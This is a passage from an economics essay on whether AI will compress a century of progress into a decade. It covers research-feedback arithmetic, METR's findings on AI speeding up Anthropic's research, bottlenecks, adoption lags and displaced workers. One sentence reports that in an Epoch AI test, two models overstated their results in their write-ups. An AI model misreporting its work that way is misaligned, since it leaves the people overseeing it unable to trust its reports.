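MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model, which allows for crowding, gives a requirement of 600 or more. The 850 figure is sensitive to the baseline, falling to about 560 if human research grows by 3.5% instead of 4%.

They then compare this requirement with two scenarios. The last column is what the simple equation gives, with λ at 1 and human research growing by 4%:

| Scenario after AI matches human researchers | Growth in AI research effort per year | Growth over ten years | Years of ordinary progress in the decade |
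|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: training runs stop growing, no software loop | 5-fold | 10 million-fold | about 315 |
| Aggressive: everything keeps growing, software loop runs | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | about 710 |

The conservative result agrees with the paper's own figure of over three hundred years. It also shows why the claim holds without a software feedback loop. The aggressive scenario ends with ten million times more research effort than the conservative one but makes only about twice as much progress, because ideas get so much harder to find. The conservative scenario already exceeds the requirement by a factor of about ten thousand, so the conclusion would hold even if that scenario were badly wrong.

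A bigger worry is how the calculation counts researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research AI gets out of a given amount of computing power. The usual models assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT model. The paper calls this implausible, which seems right.

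The 25-fold figure is a count of AI copies, and it mostly reflects gains in efficiency. If the copies can't do the hard part of the research, running ten million times as many of them won't get it done.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reasonably reply that developers can use the same computing power to run fewer, smarter models instead. They note that in some fields exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their peers, with brains about the same size, so the 25-fold figure may be too low. The disagreement is then about the starting condition, that AI can do almost all of the thinking in research. Anyone who accepts that condition has already accepted that the copies can do the hard part, and most of the uncertainty left is about when the condition will be met.

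Research also needs laboratory work, pilot plants and drug trials that can't be rushed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by multiplying the required research effort by ten, to 10,000-fold after generous rounding. Its conservative scenario still easily exceeds that figure. The factor of ten is an assumption, and whether it's anywhere near enough depends on how much slow tasks hold back fast ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could get far more out of each experiment, reuse old data, and simulate much of what scientists now test by hand.

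They also point out that progress is an average across fields. They think enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could amount to a century's worth overall, even with no advances in medicine or high-energy physics. That may be true, but it makes the claim less alarming as a prediction about jobs and politics, because a hundred years of progress in mathematics within ten years would leave most workplaces much as they were.

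If the progress reached everything, people would struggle to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first test of an atomic bomb then comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. In another version, the century keeps its normal length, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The second version is closer to the prediction, because only machines would speed up. Institutions working at their old pace would have to handle the new weapons, rights disputes and power struggles that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect in such a decade.

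### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

The best public evidence on the loop comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

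METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

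METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

The result surprised people who follow this closely. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building its own successors.)

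There are good reasons to be careful with the number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Readers also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

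The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before, at a time when AI could do far less research. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best score on a similar index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A single good idea can apparently speed up the index's growth as much as METR thinks AI assistance is doing now. This makes the 80% harder to trust than the doubling, since a new training method and AI assistance would look much the same on a graph.

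The employees' own estimates are far higher. Employees using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These estimates come partly from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

If the employees are right, and twelve times the work only doubled the pace of progress, then λ would be about 0.28, far below the 1 that the optimistic calculations assume. Either they are exaggerating or most of their extra work isn't speeding up progress, perhaps because they have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

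By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

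In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Two models that had never seen the researchers' method fell far short, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could invent one.

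These findings look contradictory, but they could all be right.

Epoch AI measured whether a model can produce a good research idea and make it work without human help, while METR measured the output of a whole company, where people still choose most of the ideas. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions. An assistant that writes the code, restarts crashed experiments and summarises the results overnight could double a team's pace without contributing any research ideas.

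The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may be real. The companies have different models and habits, and each used its own index. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR's analysis included other companies' models also suggests that part of the speed-up is specific to Anthropic.

A steady index is also weaker evidence against AI assistance than it seems. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to keep its pace. Google DeepMind's AI tools may have supplied that effort, so that progress would have slowed without them. On this reading, Kavukcuoglu could call AI's help a major factor while the trend line stayed straight. (The less charitable reading is that people who run AI labs say encouraging things in interviews. The October report at least came with measurements.)

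So AI is probably speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. For the loop to continue, faster research must also produce AI that speeds up research even more, and one doubling doesn't establish that. Most new technologies raise researchers' productivity once, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, and the gain then stops growing. A lab that doubles its pace and stays there makes two years of progress every year. Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require ten years of progress every year for the whole decade, in far more fields than AI.

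Unlike a one-off gain, the loop would have a multiplier that keeps rising, to three and then five, as the models get better. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He assumes that nothing interrupts the trend. METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

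## Why bottlenecks and slow adoption could keep change gradual

Faster AI research would not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. A company with a capable AI system can still have to wait for a permit, a delivery or a customer's signature. Economists who expect gradual change point to bottlenecks, which limit how much the economy gains from AI even if everybody uses it, and to slow adoption, which delays the gains even if there are no bottlenecks.

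### If half of all work became free

Most things people buy take many different tasks to produce, and doing more of one task rarely makes up for a lack of another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still can't treat more patients than its surgeons and nurses can handle. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If it is above 1, an abundance of some tasks can make up for scarcity in the rest, but if it is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit total output.

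Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity at 0.5, a value that goes back to an estimate across three broad groups of occupations. It also makes the arithmetic easy. Divide the economy's tasks into two halves with equal numbers of workers, and let *x* and *z* be the output of each half, both equal to 1 today. Total output is then

*Y* = 1 / (0.5/*x* + 0.5/*z*)

which is also 1 today. Now suppose machines do everything in the *x* half for nothing and in any quantity. As *x* grows, 0.5/*x* shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 2*z*. If the workers who used to do those tasks stay where they are, with nothing useful to do, *z* is still 1 and output has doubled. If they all move to the other half and do as well as the people already there, *z* rises to 2 and output quadruples.

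The machines don't have to be free to deliver most of this. If they only make the first half ten times as productive and nobody moves, output already reaches 1.82 times its old level. A hundredfold improvement brings it to 1.98. So AI that gets better and better at the same tasks soon adds almost nothing, while AI that can do more tasks adds a great deal:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay put | Output if they all move |
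|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

These limits restrict how rich the economy can get, but not how fast it gets there. A doubling spread over forty years adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, while the same doubling in ten years adds about 7, which would put growth far above its rate in the postwar boom.

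The labour market could be turbulent even if the bottleneck argument is correct. In both columns of the example, half of the workforce loses its work, and the economy gets the larger gain only if all those people change occupation.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol described a version of this problem in the 1960s. Performing a Beethoven string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory needs ever fewer workers for the same output. Musicians' pay has to rise along with factory pay to keep people in the profession, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards the goods and services that nobody has learned to produce faster, and growth comes to depend on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

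AI could face the same problem. In *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) warn that people may want only so much more finance, software and legal advice, however cheap these get. Computers are a precedent. The study found that productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

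Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a forecast around the idea. They call the tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily stand in for everything else, businesses would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. (The same test will work for AI, though perhaps not for some years, since the share also rose during the computer boom of the late 1990s.)

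Nobody has a good direct measurement of the elasticity between tasks for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti infer it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower, and Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3. But Korinek and colleagues point out that some estimates based on occupations are above 1.

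How much AI raises output depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs. Suppose AI does, for free, all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income, and everything else stays the same. Output rises by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3 and by half if it is 0.5. It more than triples if the elasticity is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti also use the weak-link model to explain past growth. They estimate that if American business had automated no new tasks after 1950, and had only improved its machines on the tasks they already did, it would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. On this account, growth comes from giving more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do. The 87% figure is less certain than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated in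 each period. If they halve the rate it gave them, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

They then run the model forward. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and gets close to 10% by 2040. Output then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

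These numbers come from a March 2026 draft that its authors call preliminary, and *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) already cites 13% for 2040 in the fast case. That case also assumes 4.2% annual growth from 2020, a pace the American economy has not sustained.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that even in the fast case, the biggest gains come last, because growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

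### Why estimates for the next decade differ tenfold

Acemoglu's ten-year projection in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses a simpler method, based on Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, for small changes, the gain in an economy's productivity equals the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there.

Acemoglu counts tasks worth 19.9% of GDP as exposed to AI, meaning that AI could substantially speed them up. He assumes that using AI will be profitable in 23% of them, which leaves tasks worth 4.6% of GDP. In those tasks, AI would cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up 57% of the total cost, so total costs would fall by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives the 0.7% gain over ten years that Acemoglu projects.

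Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and get a result almost ten times as large:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | × 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | × 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | × 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | × 1.0 |
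| Productivity growth added per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | × 9.7 |

So about half of the gap, in proportional terms, comes from how much work AI could affect. Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points with every input at the bottom of the range they consider plausible, and 1.24 with every input at the top. They also try a method that doesn't use the formula. It gives 1.3 points if AI does what electricity did for Europe, and 0.8 if it does what computers did for the United States. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their range as 0.5 to 1.3.

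Working industry by industry, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They assume that AI makes exposed tasks 30% more productive and that either 23% or 40% of firms use it after ten years. They count the benefits of cheaper services to the industries that buy them, and subtract a Baumol effect if the gains are uneven across industries. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) raises the upper estimate to 0.9 points, about equal to average annual growth in total factor productivity from all causes since 1987.

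Some of these inputs are out of date. Acemoglu's 19.9% is based on ratings of which tasks the language models of 2023 could speed up. AI agents can now complete programming tasks that would take a skilled developer a full day, so the share must be higher. Aghion and Bunel's 60% comes from a study of the abilities that occupations require. That figure counts jobs rather than tasks and was probably too high for the AI of 2024, but it seems less excessive today.

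The 23% has aged worst. It comes from a study of computer vision that compared the cost of AI systems with the wages they would save, and it holds that cost fixed for ten years. Aghion and Bunel work out that the share reaches about 50% if costs fall by 22% a year and about 80% if they halve every year. The price of running a language model of a given ability has fallen about tenfold a year. (Businesses also pay people to fit the AI into their work, and that part gets cheaper more slowly.)

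The evidence on savings per task is old too. The *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”* lists seven studies, all of which tested tools from 2020 to 2023. It also corrects earlier papers that counted a 40% time saving as a 40% productivity gain. A worker who finishes a task in 40% less time completes 67% more tasks per hour, because 1 / (1 − 0.4) is 1.67. The correction raises the average gain in the seven studies from 37% to 57%.

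There is a reason not to use the 57% figure, however. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* notes that such studies look at narrow, well-defined tasks and often train the participants, whereas only 36% of workers in one survey felt properly trained to use AI.

Other researchers have used the same framework with different inputs. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) puts the share of GDP exposed to AI at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, but still finds productivity only 1.5% higher by 2035. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic, using records of how people use Claude, estimated that AI would add 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Anthropic sells Claude, and its records cover tasks where people find AI helpful, so this estimate is probably at the optimistic end.

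Even extreme inputs don't produce explosive growth. If AI could do 60% of all work, every business used it wherever it could, and it eliminated the labour cost, the formula would give a gain of 34% over the decade, or 3% to 4% a year. Reaching Korinek's 18% requires something the formula leaves out, above all automated research. Aghion and Bunel explicitly exclude it and say their estimate may therefore be too low.

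Although AI's abilities have exceeded Acemoglu's inputs, its use has not. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 1.4% of task instances involved AI in late 2025, less than a third of the 4.6% of the economy that Acemoglu expects AI to reach within ten years.

### How long earlier technologies took

Electricity is the standard example of a technology that raised productivity only after a long delay. Factories in the 19th century ran all their machines from one long shaft turned by a water wheel or steam engine, so the machines had to stand where the shaft could drive them. The first factories to electrify mostly kept this layout and gained little. From the 1910s, owners gave each machine its own small motor and arranged the floor to suit the work, which made the assembly line possible. Aghion and Bunel, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, estimate that the productivity gains came about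 thirty years after the technology.

The gains were large when they came, but they didn't last. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, then dropped to 1.4%. With computers, American productivity growth rose from 1.4% a year to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007, then fell to 1.0%.

Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that AI's gains are due about now. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would put those gains in the 2050s. The analogy makes a delay plausible, but we can't use it to predict when the delay will end.

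*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, has the broadest measurements of adoption, covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster, with lags of more than a century for steamships and less than a decade for the internet.

These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country. AI has largely avoided them because anyone with an internet connection can use it, but there is still a delay within each country between the first firms to use a technology and the last.

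### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, used this history to make a general case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. They argue that progress in AI models shouldn't be treated as progress in the economy, because several slower steps have to happen in between.

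Researchers can invent new methods, such as better language models, very quickly. Developers then have to turn those methods into reliable products, which can take far longer than an impressive demonstration suggests, as it did with self-driving cars. Next, people and companies adopt the products, learning what they're good for and changing their habits. Last, institutions adapt as firms reorganise, professions rewrite their standards, and courts and legislatures decide who pays when something goes wrong.

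Mistakes slow adoption most where they can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests, but in real use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Hospitals that have had an experience like this will want a long trial before they trust the next system, however capable it is.

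Separating the stages matters because faster AI research shortens only some of them. Suppose, for illustration, that invention takes two years, product development three, adoption eight and institutional adaptation fifteen. Making invention ten times as fast cuts the total from 28 years to a little over 26. The remaining stages are bottlenecks, as some tasks were in the earlier argument.

### Could the obstacles give way?

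One reply is that businesses are adopting AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. About 18% of American firms used it in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the low scenario in *Miracle or Myth?* had 23% of firms using it after ten years. This comparison may somewhat overstate the speed of adoption, because the scenario may define use more strictly. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, count only regular use in a firm's core business, and project that 30% to about 60% of American firms will reach that level by 2034. The lower figure assumes that AI spreads like electricity, and the higher figure assumes that it spreads like mobile phones.

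Surveys of managers give much higher figures. In one, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and early 2026, although many of the managers saw no change in productivity over the previous three years. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish wide use from deep use, noting that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. So AI has gained users unusually fast, but its use in their work has grown much more slowly.

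A better reply, I think, is that AI can help with its own adoption.

An AI agent can help a company adopt it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory it was installed in. The agent can write the software that connects it to the company's old systems, read the company's manuals and take instructions in plain English. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) suggests modelling AI as digital workers whose number grows with investment, instead of as better equipment. A business can fit a new worker into its existing routines more easily than a new kind of machine, which would shorten product development and adoption. Institutional adaptation would probably speed up least, because a legislature would still have to debate and pass a new liability law even if an AI drafted it overnight.

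A third reply is that the bottlenecks are real but won't last. When most tasks are cheap, the remaining ones absorb most of the spending, so anyone who automates one of them makes a fortune. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks, and nobody can aim research at the expensive ones. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* calls this a weakness, and that seems to be right. In the table above, raising the share of tasks automated from half to 90% raises the limit on output from four times today's level to a hundred times. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

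Much of the remaining work is physical, so automating it depends heavily on robots. Filippucci and colleagues find larger gains when they combine AI with robotics, because more industries then benefit and the Baumol effect weakens. But the world has few robots compared with its roughly 3.6 billion workers. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.7 million industrial robots in operation in 2024 and about 542,000 new ones, roughly as many new ones as in each of the three years before. If manufacturers made ten times as many new robots, or 5.4 million a year, they would add 54 million in a decade, one for every 67 workers.

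Physical work seems unlikely to disappear as quickly as office work might, because building or converting factories to make robots takes years. Once it has those factories, industry can make robots in large numbers, since carmakers already build around 90 million vehicles a year. Each robot can also work three shifts, and better AI would make it more useful.

People may keep doing some tasks for much longer, such as running a kindergarten class, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or playing professional sport, to use Jones and Tonetti's examples. If 5% of tasks are never automated and everything else becomes free, output rises twentyfold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, even if no displaced worker moves into that 5%. At an elasticity of 0.3, it rises less than fourfold. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the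 remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

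## What happens to displaced workers, then and now

The economy gains most from automation if displaced workers move to the tasks that still need people, but not all of them manage it. Some find better jobs, some take a pay cut that lasts for years, and some stop looking for work. Economists have measured these outcomes in several earlier episodes of displacement, and they are now looking for the first signs of them with AI.

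### Displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) gives the standard account. Automation displaces labour because a machine takes over a task, and the machine's owner gets income that used to go to a worker. New tasks, such as maintaining the machine, reinstate labour by creating work for people that didn't exist before. Automation also makes goods cheaper, which raises demand for the work people still do, but this effect is small if the machine costs only slightly less than the worker did.

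New tasks have been a major source of jobs. David Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced US labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. The two effects almost cancelled out, so wages could grow with productivity. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced labour demand by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Over thirty years, that gap adds up to about a tenth of labour demand, and productivity growth was too slow to make up for it.

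Nobody has counted the tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them from the labour share in each industry. They subtract the changes that wages and equipment prices would explain, then attribute the remaining falls to automation and the remaining rises to new tasks. Anything else that lowers the labour share, such as firms gaining the power to charge higher prices, will look like automation, so the direction of the change is more believable than the exact ratio.

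With AI, much depends on whether people will do the new tasks better than machines. When spreadsheets took over adding up columns of figures, clients started asking for financial modelling, which no machine could do. Advanced AI can by definition do most work at least as well and as cheaply as people, and it's hard to see why new work would be an exception. New tasks should therefore protect workers fairly well while AI still has large gaps in its abilities, but much less well once it no longer does.

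### What earlier transitions cost workers

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual example of workers waiting a long time to share in the gains from rising productivity. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Wages began to catch up after 1840, too late for most people who were working in 1780. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages 123%. The pause is named after Friedrich Engels, who published his account of misery in England's factory towns in 1845, just as it was ending.

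Allen's explanation is that the new industries needed a lot of capital, which was scarce. Profits took a growing share of income, owners reinvested them, and wages began to rise quickly once each worker had enough equipment.

Other historians doubt that machines caused the pause, or that it was so severe. Gregory Clark's wage series shows faster growth than the one Allen uses. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied workers on annual contracts and found that day wages are a poor guide to annual earnings. Nicholas Crafts (2022) points out that workers bought mostly food, which became more expensive compared with the cloth and other goods they made. He finds that pay, measured against the price of what workers produced, roughly kept up with productivity, and that the labour share hardly changed. On that reading, the British case shows that wages can stagnate during an industrial revolution,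 but not that labour-saving machines caused the stagnation.

The averages also obscure the losses of workers whom machines replaced. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but it worked badly, and Britain still had about 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in 1830. By 1850, only about 43,000 remained. Their pay had fallen by more than half in the 25 years after 1805, long before their numbers collapsed, so employment figures from the 1820s would not have shown the harm.

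AI resembles the British case in that it needs enormous investment, and much of the early income goes to the owners of the capital, in this case chips and data centres. But the workers it threatens are mostly educated, can vote and live in countries with unemployment insurance. In Allen's account, the pause ended and wages rose because more capital made each worker more valuable. More capital may not raise wages this time if it consists of machines that do the workers' jobs.

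Chinese import competition is a more recent and better measured case. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with those whose industries faced little. To separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries. Over a decade, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker cut the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points and average weekly pay by about 0.75%. They attribute roughly a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to this competition.

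What surprised economists most was how few people moved away. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues followed both the towns and the workers through 2019. After 2010, the number of jobs in the affected places more than recovered. But the new jobs, many of them in lower-paid services, went mainly to people who had been too young to work when the shock came, and to immigrants. A town can get over a shock that its laid-off furniture makers never get over. (The shock also changed how those places voted.)

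Office workers threatened by AI tend to live in large cities with many kinds of employers, so in that respect they're better placed than the furniture makers. This helps only if the other employers are hiring. Chinese imports hit some industries but not accountants, schools or hospitals, whereas AI could hit most kinds of office work at about the same time.

The classic evidence on individual workers is *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), in which Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986. They followed people who had spent at least six years with an employer and then left while it was cutting a large part of its workforce. These workers' earnings started to fall about three years before they left, dropped sharply when they did, and about six years later were still around 25% below what they would otherwise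 have been. Even those who found work in the same industry had large earnings losses.

Laid-off workers lose more earnings when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) estimate that men displaced in mass layoffs lose, over the following twenty years, the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former pay if national unemployment is below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it is above 8%. A wave of AI layoffs could itself raise unemployment enough to increase each displaced worker's losses.

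Governments can reduce these losses. One American programme for workers displaced by trade pays some older workers part of the difference between their old and new wages when they take a lower-paid job. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* cites evidence that such support shortened unemployment by 1.26 quarters on average, raised total earnings by over $18,000 and paid for itself. These results come from an economy in which other jobs were available.

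Pennsylvania's experience may not carry over directly, because many of its displaced workers had well-paid factory jobs and lost them in a deep recession. The larger problem with the comparison is that AI so far seems to be leading employers to hire fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff.

For people starting their careers, a better comparison is with those who graduate in a recession. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadian graduates who entered the labour market when unemployment was 5 percentage points higher earned about 9% less at first. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. It was much smaller than the loss in Pennsylvania, but recovery depends on the recession ending and ordinary career ladders still existing.

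### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence on AI and jobs comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment by age at a fixed set of ADP's client firms from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. These firms employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any given month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

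Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 is 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

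Employers produced the gap by hiring less. Since 2022, the chance that a young worker leaves or loses a job has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. The decline in young workers' employment also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using records of Claude conversations and found that young workers' employment fell where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly used it to assist them, young workers did about as well as before, and workers over 40 did slightly better.

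One possible reason is that beginners mostly know what they learned from books and lectures, which language models have also learned from. Senior workers also know things that nobody has written down, such as which clients panic and which shortcuts have caused trouble.

New graduates seem to be worse off because there are fewer entry-level jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors. The fall in earnings is larger than the 9% for Canadians who graduated in a recession, even though the United States isn't in one.

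But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026, compared with either earlier summers or older graduates. They used the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found no significant increase even when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

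Both results can be right. If the most exposed degrees make up a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point loss among them is a 1-point loss overall, which is hard to detect in a household survey. A marketing graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, so this kind of setback doesn't show up in the unemployment rate.

### Could something else explain the gap?

Interest rates are the most popular alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began to raise them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. Google economists made this argument soon after the first version of the ADP study appeared, according to Fortune (2026). Other candidates are remote work, which may make beginners harder to train, and the damage the pandemic did to young people's education.

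Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by adding controls. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026:

| Controls | Shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
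| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods. Education explains about half. With all three controls, the remaining 8 points have a standard error of 5.7, so they could be noise.

It's unclear whether to control for education. If AI replaces what people learn at university, it will hurt occupations with many graduates, and controlling for education will remove part of the effect being measured. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the control is appropriate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

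They also found that employment trends in the exposed occupations already differed from those in other occupations before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after late 2022, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain as the effect of a temporary shock.

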